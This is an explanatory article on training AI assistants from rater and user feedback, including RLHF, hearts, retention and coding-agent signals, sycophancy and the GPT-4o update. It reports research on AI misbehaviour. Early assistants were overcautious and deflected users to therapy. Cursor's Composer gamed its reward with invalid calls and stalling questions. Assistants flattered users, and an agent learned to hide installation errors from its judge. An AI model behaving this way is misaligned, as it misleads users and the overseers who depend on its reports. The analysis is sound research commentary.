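Bai and colleagues saw a similar loss in their small models, but their larger ones improved on nearly every standard test they tried, including HellaSwag. It isn't clear why the two projects got different results. The larger Anthropic models also got better at programming, even though the feedback contained hardly any code. This gain was modest, and it disappeared when the prompt included faulty code. Showing the original programming model a few examples in the prompt worked slightly better than training on feedback.

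Training assistants to avoid harm made some of them too cautious. Earlier versions of Anthropic's assistant recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed even slight displeasure. Refusing or deflecting is an easy way to score well on hostile messages, and a model can learn to do this long before it learns to be useful. Anthropic reduced the problem by including more ordinary requests in training.

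When Sparrow was trained only for preference, raters liked its replies much better, but it broke its rules more often. Adding a rule-based reward and examples of hostile conversation reduced the violations, and raters still preferred the result to the untrained model.

Bias hardly improved in any of the three systems. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to use respectful language, but it was no better on two tests of social stereotypes. The responses of Anthropic's assistant were more positive about every racial and religious group tested, but its gender biases stayed close to those of the original model.

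Sparrow's answers became more stereotyped after training. Glaese and colleagues scored them on a scale where 0 is balanced and 1 means that every answer follows the stereotype. On questions about gender and occupation, the score rose from 0.06 to 0.10. On questions that didn't contain enough information for an answer, the average rose from 0.05 to 0.10, with increases in 10 of 11 categories. The trained model was less likely to answer "I don't know", and its guesses tended to follow the stereotype.

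Some biases are hard to fix because raters judge one reply at a time. A rater can object to an insulting reply but may miss a bias that shows up only across many replies. If an assistant rarely mentions women when people ask about notable scientists, each answer may look fine on its own.

### Asking better questions

The three early systems learned mostly from judgements of single replies, whereas Wu and colleagues trained CollabLLM on simulated conversations so that it would ask useful questions. The reward for each conversation combined task success, an AI judge's rating of how interactive the assistant was, and a deduction for length, with no human judgements involved.

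One CollabLLM example shows why looking ahead helps. A user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The original model writes one immediately, but its function also converts everything to lower case and deletes common words, which the user didn't want. Even after the user corrects it, the final program is wrong. CollabLLM first asks about these choices, and its program passes every test. A judge that scored only the first reply for helpfulness rated the original model's program higher. When the score also included the next two turns, CollabLLM's questions scored much higher.

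The researchers tested the method on a small open model with 8 billion parameters. For comparison, they also gave the original model a prompt that encouraged it to ask questions. A language model played the user in all three tasks:

| Task and measure | Original model | Prompted to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: similarity to a target article, out of 100 | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programming: share of programs passing tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
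| Mathematics: share of correct answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

Wu and colleagues summarise this as an average relative improvement of 18.5% over the prompted model. The absolute gains are about two to four points on low scores. Interactivity improved much more, with the AI judge's rating on documents rising from 62 to 92 out of 100.

The study with 201 people is stronger evidence. Participants wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement over at least eight turns with one of the three assistants, without knowing which. Of those who used CollabLLM, 57% gave their finished document a top rating, compared with 39% of those who used the original model. CollabLLM users also finished sooner than people using the original model, and were 15.6% faster than people whose assistant was only prompted to ask questions. Ratings of the original model fell later in the conversation, while CollabLLM's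 rose.

Participants' comments help explain the difference. One complained that the original model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything", and another found that the prompted assistant kept repeating its questions. CollabLLM users liked being made to think of things they hadn't considered, although one had to repeat information. The participants rated their own documents, so the study shows that they were happier with the writing but not whether other readers would be.

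CollabLLM also asked for clarification when it didn't need to. On a separate set of questions about short texts, it answered only 72% of the clear ones directly, down from 90% for the original model, though it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16%. Whether that is a good trade-off depends on the task. An unnecessary question takes a few seconds, which matters little before writing a long document but is irritating when somebody wants to know a date.

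### Speaking as well as writing

When an assistant speaks, people also react to its voice. Arora, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, used automatic judges to build about 166,000 comparisons from recorded telephone conversations. Some comparisons concerned what the system said. Others kept the words the same and varied how natural or intelligible the speech sounded, or how well its emotion matched a real person's reply. The team then trained the system by direct preference optimisation.

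The voice improved far more than the content of the replies. Training for sound quality alone raised an automatic estimate of naturalness from 2.16 to 3.06. Training for content alone raised a language model's rating of the replies only from 6.18 to 6.33 out of 10, mainly because the share scoring below 5 fell from 10.2% to 7.1%. A version that could listen and speak at the same time improved only from 5.95 to 6.00 on the same scale.

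The goals also conflicted. Training only on emotion brought the system's tone closer to that of human speakers, but training on all the goals together made the emotional match worse than before any of this training. The researchers suspect that the reward for sensible content encouraged safe, generic replies, which leave little to be expressive about. No people listened to the results, so the study didn't test whether callers would notice the clearer voice or the worse emotional match.

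### When the same kind of people train and grade the agent

Paid raters supplied the judgements that trained most of these systems, and people doing much the same job then graded the systems. Persuasive mistakes can deceive both groups. If raters like confident answers and seldom check facts, training will make the answers more confident and the grades will go up, even if the answers are no better.

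Ouyang and colleagues tested part of this objection. A second group of contractors, who had produced no training data and hadn't taken the screening test, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original contractors did. The team also divided the original contractors into five groups and trained reward models on data from four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the people they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy and those of the group left out with 69.6%.

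InstructGPT therefore learned more than the quirks of 40 individuals. But the new and old contractors came from the same hiring platforms, and neither group had written the customers' prompts, so both had to guess what the customers wanted. This test would have missed a taste or blind spot that most contractors shared. Other graders might also have disagreed more. At Anthropic, researchers' choices matched the crowdworkers' only about 63% of the time.

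In DeepMind's live test, no one had to guess what a setter intended, because each setter judged the agent's response to their own request. But the setters were still participants in the same project. The objection doesn't apply at all to the positioning task or Anthropic's programming test, because a program did the grading, though the gain on the programming test was much smaller. Sparrow's fact-checkers relied on outside sources instead of their first impressions, but they were on the team that built it.

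The people who tested CollabLLM had no part in its training, and the time they saved doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Its interactivity scores are less independent of training, because an AI judge rated interactivity in both training and testing.

The spoken-dialogue results are the most open to doubt. The researchers used the same automatic estimate of naturalness to choose training examples and to grade the finished system, and they judged content in training and testing with language models from the same family. They hadn't trained on the overlap between the system's words and a real person's reply. That measure fell from 12.1 to 11.9 after training for content, though it rose in the version that could listen while speaking. Word overlap is a crude measure, since a good reply can use entirely different words.

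## Learning from the people who use a deployed agent

Users know what they wanted from an agent, whereas paid raters have to guess. Once an agent is in use, its developer can collect users' reactions on real tasks, at little extra cost and in far larger numbers than raters could supply, though this can mean that staff read private chats. The tasks are also somewhat more varied. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, measured how much requests differed from one another in WildChat, a public log of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. The average distance between requests was 0.865, compared with 0.848 in HelpSteer2, a dataset built for preference training, and 0.751 in Anthropic's 2022 dataset.

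*Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) argues that an agent should never stop learning if it still receives a reward signal after release, because no finite training phase can cover everything it will meet. One of its examples is Lyft, whose system for assigning drivers to riders learns from the results of its own matches and brought in over $30 million of extra revenue a year. Lyft can record whether a ride took place, but most conversations have no such clear outcome, so developers have to infer success from what users do next.

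Explicit praise is rare, partly because satisfied users often just leave. Jin and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the user messages in WildChat and found praise in only 1.25% of them. Praise can also mislead. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that the requests leading to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and in the examples they read, users praised the model for going along with improper requests. *WildReward* (2026) notes that users may also complain when an assistant correctly refuses a sensitive question. Refusals made up less than 3% of the replies that Liu and colleagues sampled and were about as common before praise as before complaints, so most complaints had another cause.

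### Longer chats and returning users

Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with characters designed as friends, mentors or fictional figures, trained models on its users' behaviour early on. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, wanted to make these characters more engaging without paying anyone to rank replies. They automatically labelled replies from 50 million partial conversations. One type of label recorded whether the user continued the conversation after a reply, and another whether the user pressed the button for a different reply.

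A small reward model learned to predict these labels. The app used it for best-of-n sampling, choosing one of four candidate replies to each user message, so the chatbot's weights never changed. Each tenfold increase in training examples added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while a tenfold increase in the reward model's size added about 5.

The company then tested three reward models on separate groups of new users for 30 days. The table shows the change relative to a chatbot with no reward model.

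| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations most improved user retention the least. A user who asks for another reply is rejecting a particular message, whereas a conversation can end for reasons unrelated to the agent's replies. The reward model that predicted both events gave the highest retention, but its lead over the one that predicted only requests for another reply was within the margin of error.

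Star ratings were less useful. Because users gave the maximum of four stars in 84% of ratings, the rare low ratings carried most of the information. A reward model trained to predict four-star replies made no clear difference to conversation length, but reward models trained to avoid one-star or two-star replies lengthened conversations by about 9 or 10%.

None of these measures shows whether people were glad they spent the time. Users can return to a chatbot because they enjoy talking to it or because it encourages a habit they would rather not have. Such habits are a particular worry with vulnerable users.

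### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Meta used a similar signal to change the model itself. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a message to give it a heart, and about 0.1% of messages receive one. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, chose hearts partly because they were linked to continued use. Users who gave hearts to a 10-percentage-point larger share of replies on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This is only a correlation, and people who already like a chatbot may be more likely both to give hearts and to return.

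The researchers trained a reward model on a million replies, each labelled according to whether it had received a heart. They raised the share of replies with hearts to 10%, which is higher than the natural rate. Meta had already run live tests of ten earlier versions of the chatbot. The reward model's average scores for those versions had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in how often users gave hearts during the tests.

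They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on three rewards: helpfulness, safety and the predicted probability of a heart. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in every version, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. During training, which included a KL penalty, the model wrote four replies to each prompt and learned from the one that scored best.

Finally, Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions, with at least a million prompts for each. The first row of the table shows the reported rates as hearts per million replies. The helpfulness, safety and refusal figures come from separate tests on fixed prompts.

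| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Mistaken refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The increases in hearts were 9.7% and 28%. The 28% increase was from 1,000 to 1,280 hearts per million replies. The 95% confidence interval runs from 187 to 374 extra hearts per million replies for the larger increase and from 7 to 187 for the smaller one. These intervals treat every reply as independent, but one enthusiastic user may give many hearts, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

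In Han and colleagues' results, the aggressive version gained 28% more hearts but lost 16% in helpfulness, while the moderate version gained 9.7% and lost 4%. They describe some trade-off as seemingly unavoidable. Yet their introduction reports up to 28% more hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", and their conclusion makes a similar claim. The results don't support this for the aggressive version, though the moderate version comes closer.

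The percentages for helpfulness are also hard to interpret, because only differences between Bradley-Terry scores are meaningful. If these scores are on the usual scale, a gap of 0.25 means that raters would prefer the original version's reply to the aggressive version's about 56% of the time. They would prefer it to the moderate version's about 52% of the time. Helpfulness therefore fell modestly, as estimated by a reward model. Nobody asked users which version was more helpful.

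The aggressive version also said goodbye when the user wasn't leaving. In one conversation the user typed gibberish several times, and the chatbot answered each message with a farewell. People tend to give a heart as they close a conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average message to receive one. The reward model learned to associate farewells with hearts, although users had probably decided to leave before the farewell. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

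The extra farewells can explain only a small part of the gain. If a farewell doubles the chance of a heart, raising the share of farewells from 0.72% to 2.8% adds about 2% to the total number of hearts. Most of the increase presumably came from the change in tone. The chatbot became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

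That is an improvement if users wanted a warmer companion, but the reward model was poor at distinguishing true statements from false ones. It also sometimes penalised justified refusals, and filtering the training data hardly helped. Meta relied on the separate safety reward to correct for this. An agent that is warm but inaccurate can start to flatter users, the fault that led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update in 2025.

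### Code that programmers keep

A programmer's reaction to code is often more informative than a heart, because the programmer has to work with the result. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, began with Tab, which suggests the programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer accepts with probability p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

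0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore earns the most reward on average by showing a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. Withholding the rest is useful because an unwanted suggestion interrupts the programmer, and sometimes even a perfect model couldn't know what the programmer will do next. The actual reward also depends on a suggestion's size and on later suggestions elsewhere in the code.

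Like Anthropic, Cursor collects fresh feedback on each new version, but it does so every few hours rather than every week. Cursor handles over 400 million requests a day, so it took only one and a half to two hours to release a version and collect enough data for the next step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), with fewer interruptions.

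Jackson, Trapani and colleagues' *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026) describes how Cursor applied the approach to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. Cursor learns from real users mainly because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing the agent. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, converts their responses into rewards and updates the model. It then runs a set of tests and releases the new version if they show no significant regression. The whole cycle takes about five hours.

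In live comparisons using Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. The company ran these tests itself and published no sample sizes, margins of error or starting rates. The faster responses may account for some of the drop in dissatisfied follow-ups, since at Chai, adding one second of delay shortened conversations by 3%.

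Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards. The first involved the tool calls it makes to do things like read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call, and Composer learned to produce invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Suppose a success earns 1 and a failure earns −1. A real attempt with a 30% chance of success then has an expected reward of −0.4, while an invalid call receives no penalty. Training makes the recorded failures less probable, and some of that probability can shift to invalid calls. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

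Composer's other way of exploiting the reward was harder to spot because it looked like good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it couldn't be penalised for code it didn't write. It began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Good questions can save a lot of work, as the experiments with CollabLLM showed, but here they let Composer avoid penalties. Cursor noticed the problem in its monitoring and changed the reward.

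Tab's simplified reward also carries no penalty for doing nothing. That isn't a problem for Tab, because nobody has asked for a suggestion and making none is reasonable. But Composer has a request to fulfil, so a reward that doesn't penalize inaction gives it an incentive not to try.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is a greater risk with live training but harder to get away with, because users who need working code will object. That is plausible for broken calls and endless questions, but less convincing for faults that users can't see. A security flaw may stay in the code for months without anyone complaining, and meanwhile the edit counts as a success.

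Tencent's code-completion tool learns from the code that programmers finally leave in place. Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Echo*, describe how it works:

1. The software notes the text before and after the cursor when the tool makes a suggestion.
2. It follows the gap between them while the programmer accepts, edits or replaces the suggestion.
3. When the programmer moves to another file or changes the surrounding text, the software takes whatever fills the gap.
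4. A language model cuts this down to the length of one useful suggestion, and further checks remove faulty code and passwords.
5. The completion model learns by imitation to produce that code.

Like an edited chat reply, the final code shows what the person wanted instead. The model receives no reward, so this isn't reinforcement learning.

Over five months, the share of code suggestions that Tencent's programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The share of code written by the AI also rose, from 35.2% to 38.3%, which suggests that acceptance didn't rise just because the tool stopped attempting difficult suggestions. External users accepted 25.0% of the old model's suggestions and 37.6% of the new model's, so the model hadn't merely learned the habits of Tencent's staff.

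Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the final code may be a quick workaround instead of a good solution. And if a programmer accepts a faulty suggestion without reading it, the model can be trained on its own mistake as if it were the right answer.

### Learning from written corrections

Chat users often explain what was wrong with a reply. In Jin and colleagues' analysis of WildChat, 26.5% of user messages were retries with feedback, such as a request for more detail or a reminder about a word limit. After the fifth turn, the share was 83%.

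These figures probably include some messages that weren't corrections. In one example, a user asked what wearing a hood signified in a fictional world, then asked how different social classes in that world saw the practice. GPT-4o classed the second message as feedback, but the user may have been happy with the first answer and curious to know more.

Jin and colleagues turned the conversations into training data in two ways. In the first, a small Llama model rewrote the unsatisfactory reply based on the user's feedback. The rewrite became the preferred reply in a comparison and the original the rejected one. The second method also works for requests the user never followed up on. A language model used each user's past messages to summarise what they seemed to like, and the assistant wrote 64 replies to a request. An existing reward model scored the replies in light of that summary, and the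 highest- and lowest-scoring replies formed a comparison. In both cases, the researchers trained the assistant by direct preference optimisation, with the summary of the user's preferences as part of the input.

They tested the results on conversations from 100 users. OpenAI's o3 model judged whether each user would prefer the new reply or ChatGPT's original.

| Training | Win rate against ChatGPT's original replies |
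|---|---|
| None | 32.5% |
| Rewrites made without the user's feedback | 46.3% |
| Rewrites made with the user's feedback | 52.0% |
| Reward model without the user's preferences | 47.9% |
| Reward model with the user's preferences | 51.3% |

Most of the improvement didn't depend on what users had said. Rewriting replies without the feedback raised the win rate by 13.8 points, and using the feedback added another 5.7. Ten people who each judged 50 replies preferred the two feedback-based assistants to the untrained one 72.6% and 74.0% of the time. Their judgments confirm that training helped, but don't show how much the users' feedback contributed.

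The method also needed a lot of filtering. Training on unfiltered rewrites raised the score on the user-based test by only 2.5 points, compared with about 23 after filtering. The researchers used a reward model to discard rewrites that scored below the original, so learning from users' feedback still required a conventional reward model.

The training data in these experiments combined real user messages with replies the users had never seen. To avoid training on ChatGPT's output, the researchers had the Llama model write new replies to fit around each user's messages. A complaint about a missing detail might therefore follow a reply that included the detail.

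Simulated users appeared only in the mathematics experiment. The researchers took 10,000 wrong solutions in which people had already marked the mistakes, and a program simulated a user who pointed out the first wrong step without correcting it. Training on the resulting rewrites raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. The program always had the location of the mistake, but a real person asking for help with mathematics often wouldn't know it.

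Liu and colleagues got less encouraging results when they had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrite replies that users had complained about. They trained the 7-billion-parameter model Vicuna on the rewrites and compared it with a version trained on fresh answers to the same requests. With feedback from WildChat, the model trained on rewrites scored 6.86 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, while the one trained on fresh answers scored 6.38. On WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests, the model trained on rewrites scored 23.4, below both the version trained on fresh answers (28.0) and Vicuna before this training (26.0).

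One explanation they offer is that WildBench requests are already clear, and a model that has learned to look for unstated wishes may follow clear instructions less closely. This fits the results of Jin and colleagues, whose feedback-based rewrites helped most when the test accounted for a particular user's preferences. On two standard tests of following instructions, those rewrites scored only about a point higher than rewrites made without feedback.

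A developer can also use the follow-up message without writing a new reply. In the method of Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, the model calculates the probability of each word in its old reply twice, once as usual and once with the user's next message added to the prompt. The training signal for a word is:

ln(probability with the follow-up / probability without it)

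Suppose a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet, gets "YES, water is wet", and replies "I said YES or NO only." With the complaint in view, the model might lower the probability it gives the word "water" from 0.5 to 0.05. The training signal for that word is ln(0.05/0.5), or about −2.3, which makes the word less likely next time. If the follow-up has nothing to do with the reply, the probabilities should hardly change, so the model learns little from it.

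Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small models on 14,000 real conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Most gains were small. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 rose from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model compares replies. The 4-billion-parameter version gained 8.2 points on the same test but lost 1.2 points on difficult mathematics and coding prompts. The researchers also showed that a model could adapt to individual simulated users over time.

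### Satisfaction, habit and success

A heart reaction mostly shows that the user enjoyed that moment, and a long conversation or a return visit may reflect habit. The code users keep and the corrections they write track success more closely, but only as far as users can tell whether the agent succeeded.

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested what happens when users can't tell whether an agent has succeeded. Small language models worked on simulated tasks by day and trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. In some runs, the judge was a separate model that saw the request and the user's reaction but not the outcome. On customer-service tasks, the simulated customer saw the conversation but not the company's database, and so didn't know whether the agent had really made a change. The judge read the customers' reactions correctly, yet 80% of the attempts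 it accepted were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. Interpreting the reactions better couldn't have solved this, because the customers themselves didn't know whether the agent had succeeded.

The results were better on shopping tasks, where the simulated user knew whether the purchase was right. But one version of the judge scored polite resignation as approval, and three of its five runs collapsed after the first night of training. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five runs stayed close to a model trained on the true outcomes. But users rarely gave clear verdicts, and by day 60 performance had fallen to the level of a model that judged its own work.

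Across 97 two-week shopping runs, final results tended to be worse when a larger share of the accepted attempts were failures (rank correlation −0.81). This shows that a developer can't judge a feedback signal by its volume alone. The models had at most 1.7 billion parameters and all the users were simulated, so the experiment doesn't show how often this pattern would occur in a real product.

Combining signals with different faults may help. Meta's hearts rewarded ending a conversation, while Chai's continuation labels rewarded prolonging it, so an agent trained on both would gain less by exploiting either signal. But hearts and chat length can both rise while the agent gives false information, so combining them doesn't measure accuracy.

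Developers can also wait to collect feedback until the user has seen the result, as Liang and colleagues did with their simulated shoppers. Jackson and colleagues expect this to happen naturally as coding agents take on longer tasks. At present, Composer usually gets a reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit. An agent that works alone for several hours will get fewer reactions, but each will be about a finished piece of work.

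## Behaviour that wins approval without deserving it

An agent trained on human judgements earns reward according to what the judge believes about its behaviour. It can earn more reward by doing the task better or by making the same work look better, and training reinforces whichever raises the score. The agent doesn't have to plan a deception. If replies that hide a mistake happen to score well during training, they become more common.

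Lang and colleagues express the problem as a formula. A judge who sees the observations o may be unsure which course of events s produced them. The judge's estimate of how well things went is then:

estimated value(o) = sum over all s of B(s|o) × G(s)

Here G(s) is how good the events really were, and B(s|o) is the probability the judge assigns to those events. RLHF trains the agent to maximise the estimate, but the developer wants it to maximise G. The two would agree on average if the judge knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly from the evidence, but no real judge does. An agent that can change B in its favour gets more reward without improving G.

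### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear instead of what is accurate or useful. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found sycophancy in all of them. The assistants were more positive about an argument if the user claimed to like it or to have written it. When a user questioned a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake 98% of the time.

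Those models are long out of date, but the researchers also looked for a cause in the training data. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from the helpfulness comparisons that Anthropic published in 2022 and had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or closer to the user's own views. They then fitted a statistical model to predict the rater's choice from the labels. It was right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a large reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. But no single feature changed the probability that raters would choose a reply by more than about six percentage points, and raters also tended to prefer the more truthful reply.

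The reward model used to train Claude 2 had learned partly from these comparisons. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and checked how the model scored replies that persuasively endorsed them. The endorsement scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored lower than a correction that explained the error, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers, who couldn't look anything up, also chose the truth less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They couldn't always tell which reply was right, and vanity can't explain their errors because they weren't the ones who held the mistaken belief.

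Using this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model became more likely to tailor its feedback to the user's tastes and to repeat the user's mistakes. But when the researchers used the reward model only to pick the best of up to 32 replies, some kinds of sycophancy declined. The model was also somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

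As a simple remedy, Sharma and colleagues had the reward model score each conversation as if the user had begun by asking for truthful answers. This helped a little. They tested it by having the reward model pick the best of 4,096 replies for each misconception, all from a model told to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, the ordinary reward model picked a sycophantic reply about 75% of the time. A perfect judge would have done so only about 25% of the time, when hardly any truthful reply was available.

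However, agreeing with a user who is right isn't a fault, and the 2023 analysis didn't separate warranted from unwarranted agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separates them in three sets of human comparisons: Anthropic's; one from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote between two models' replies; and Community Alignment, which used annotators in five countries. The table shows how often the reply that people preferred agreed with the user more or less than the alternative.

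| Comparisons | Preferred reply agreed more | Equally | Less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2022 data | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The preference for agreement was weak and often strongest where the user's claim was valid, but it sometimes persisted when the user was wrong. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

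These results are evidence against the simple explanation that raters like flattery. The training method could still be at fault, because a reward model trained mostly on valid claims can learn to reward agreement in general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train an assistant on the comparisons, so they couldn't measure how much of this tendency it would learn.

Replacing the human judge with an AI can introduce its own bias. The same team had Claude Opus write grading instructions for 20 values, including supportiveness and social harmony. It wasn't asked to reward agreement, but its instructions for social harmony favoured avoiding "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 steps of training with such instructions, a small Llama model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests, compared with 36.9% when the instructions favoured the opposite of each value.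 After ten steps, the gap had been 0.3 points. The team deliberately picked values that seemed likely to cause trouble, and randomly chosen values had effects in both directions, so the three-point gap isn't an estimate of the typical harm.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

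OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Developers often combine several rewards so that each can make up for the others' faults, but this works only if the right ones have enough weight. As an invented example, suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 1 point above a flattering one, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score the flattering reply 3 points above the honest one. If the ratings have 20% of the weight, the honest reply scores higher overall by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. If they have 30%, the flattering reply scores higher by 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, so training favours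 flattery even though neither signal has changed.

OpenAI's automatic tests before the release generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI hadn't asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. None of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease and released the update.

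The user trial was unlikely to catch this fault because it relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and a model trained to earn a thumbs-up would do well on those measures.

The update finished reaching users on Friday 25 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to limit the damage, then began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to let behaviour problems block a launch even if the numbers look good, and to take testers' impressions more seriously. It also proposed an extra trial phase for volunteers. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter note from the same week, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily.

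### Whether users tire of flattery

Long-term satisfaction is a better reward only if people eventually notice that flattery isn't helping them. The experiments so far give little reason to expect that they will.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an assistant for eight rounds. Half of the assistants were sycophantic. People who talked to these rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the replies 9% higher in quality, trusted the assistant more and were keener to use it again. Training on these users' approval would have rewarded the assistant for replies that made them less willing to repair their conflicts.

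The researchers checked that the sycophantic assistant in this experiment endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models did. They also gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the community had decided that the poster was in the wrong, and the models said the poster wasn't 51% of the time.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Some discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic assistant, others with a neutral or challenging one, and a control group used no assistant. People felt more understood by the sycophantic assistant than by the neutral one from the start, and the difference grew. By the end, users of the sycophantic assistant were less satisfied with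 their interactions with other people than users of the neutral one were (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

That difference is small, and the researchers had classed the measure as exploratory. They found no significant effect on intellectual humility or on how much time people spent with others. In a separate test, 500 people tried all three kinds of assistant without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mainly because it was easy to talk to and made them feel understood. Three weeks of use evidently didn't put people off, so a reward based on satisfaction over that period would probably have favoured the sycophantic assistant too.

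Delayed feedback works better when the user learns something new during the delay, as the simulated shoppers did in Liang and colleagues' study. But after a quarrel with a friend, the user may never learn who was right. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulated outcome may also be inadequate when events unfold in several stages.

### Hiding bad news

Lang and colleagues give the example of an agent that installs software while the judge reads only the log. The agent can add a command that suppresses error messages. If the log doesn't mention the installation, the judge can't tell whether the agent never tried to install the software, or tried, failed and hid the error.

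Suppose a successful installation is worth 6, a failed one −4 and skipping it 0. Suppressing the errors costs another 1, because the user can't see what went wrong. Half of all attempts succeed, and a successful attempt looks equally good to the judge either way. A judge who sees a silent log thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent hid a failure and an 80% chance that it skipped the step. With these invented numbers, the average values are:

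| What the agent does | True value | Value to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the installation | 0 | −1 |
| Installs with normal messages | 1 | 1 |
| Installs with errors hidden | 0 | 2.5 |

RLHF would teach this agent to hide its errors. The agent would earn more reward for showing normal messages only if the judge were more than 80% sure that a log with no error messages meant a hidden failure. When Lang and colleagues trained agents in a small simulation of this example, the agents switched between the two behaviours exactly at the predicted point.

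Lang and colleagues call this fault deceptive inflation, because the agent raises its score by making the judge overestimate how well it did. Its counterpart is overjustification, in which the agent wastes effort proving that it did well. For example, if a successful installation normally leaves no message and the judge assumes that silence means the agent skipped it, the agent may learn to print a long log that the user doesn't want. They compare this to a PhD student who spends the weekly meeting accounting for last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

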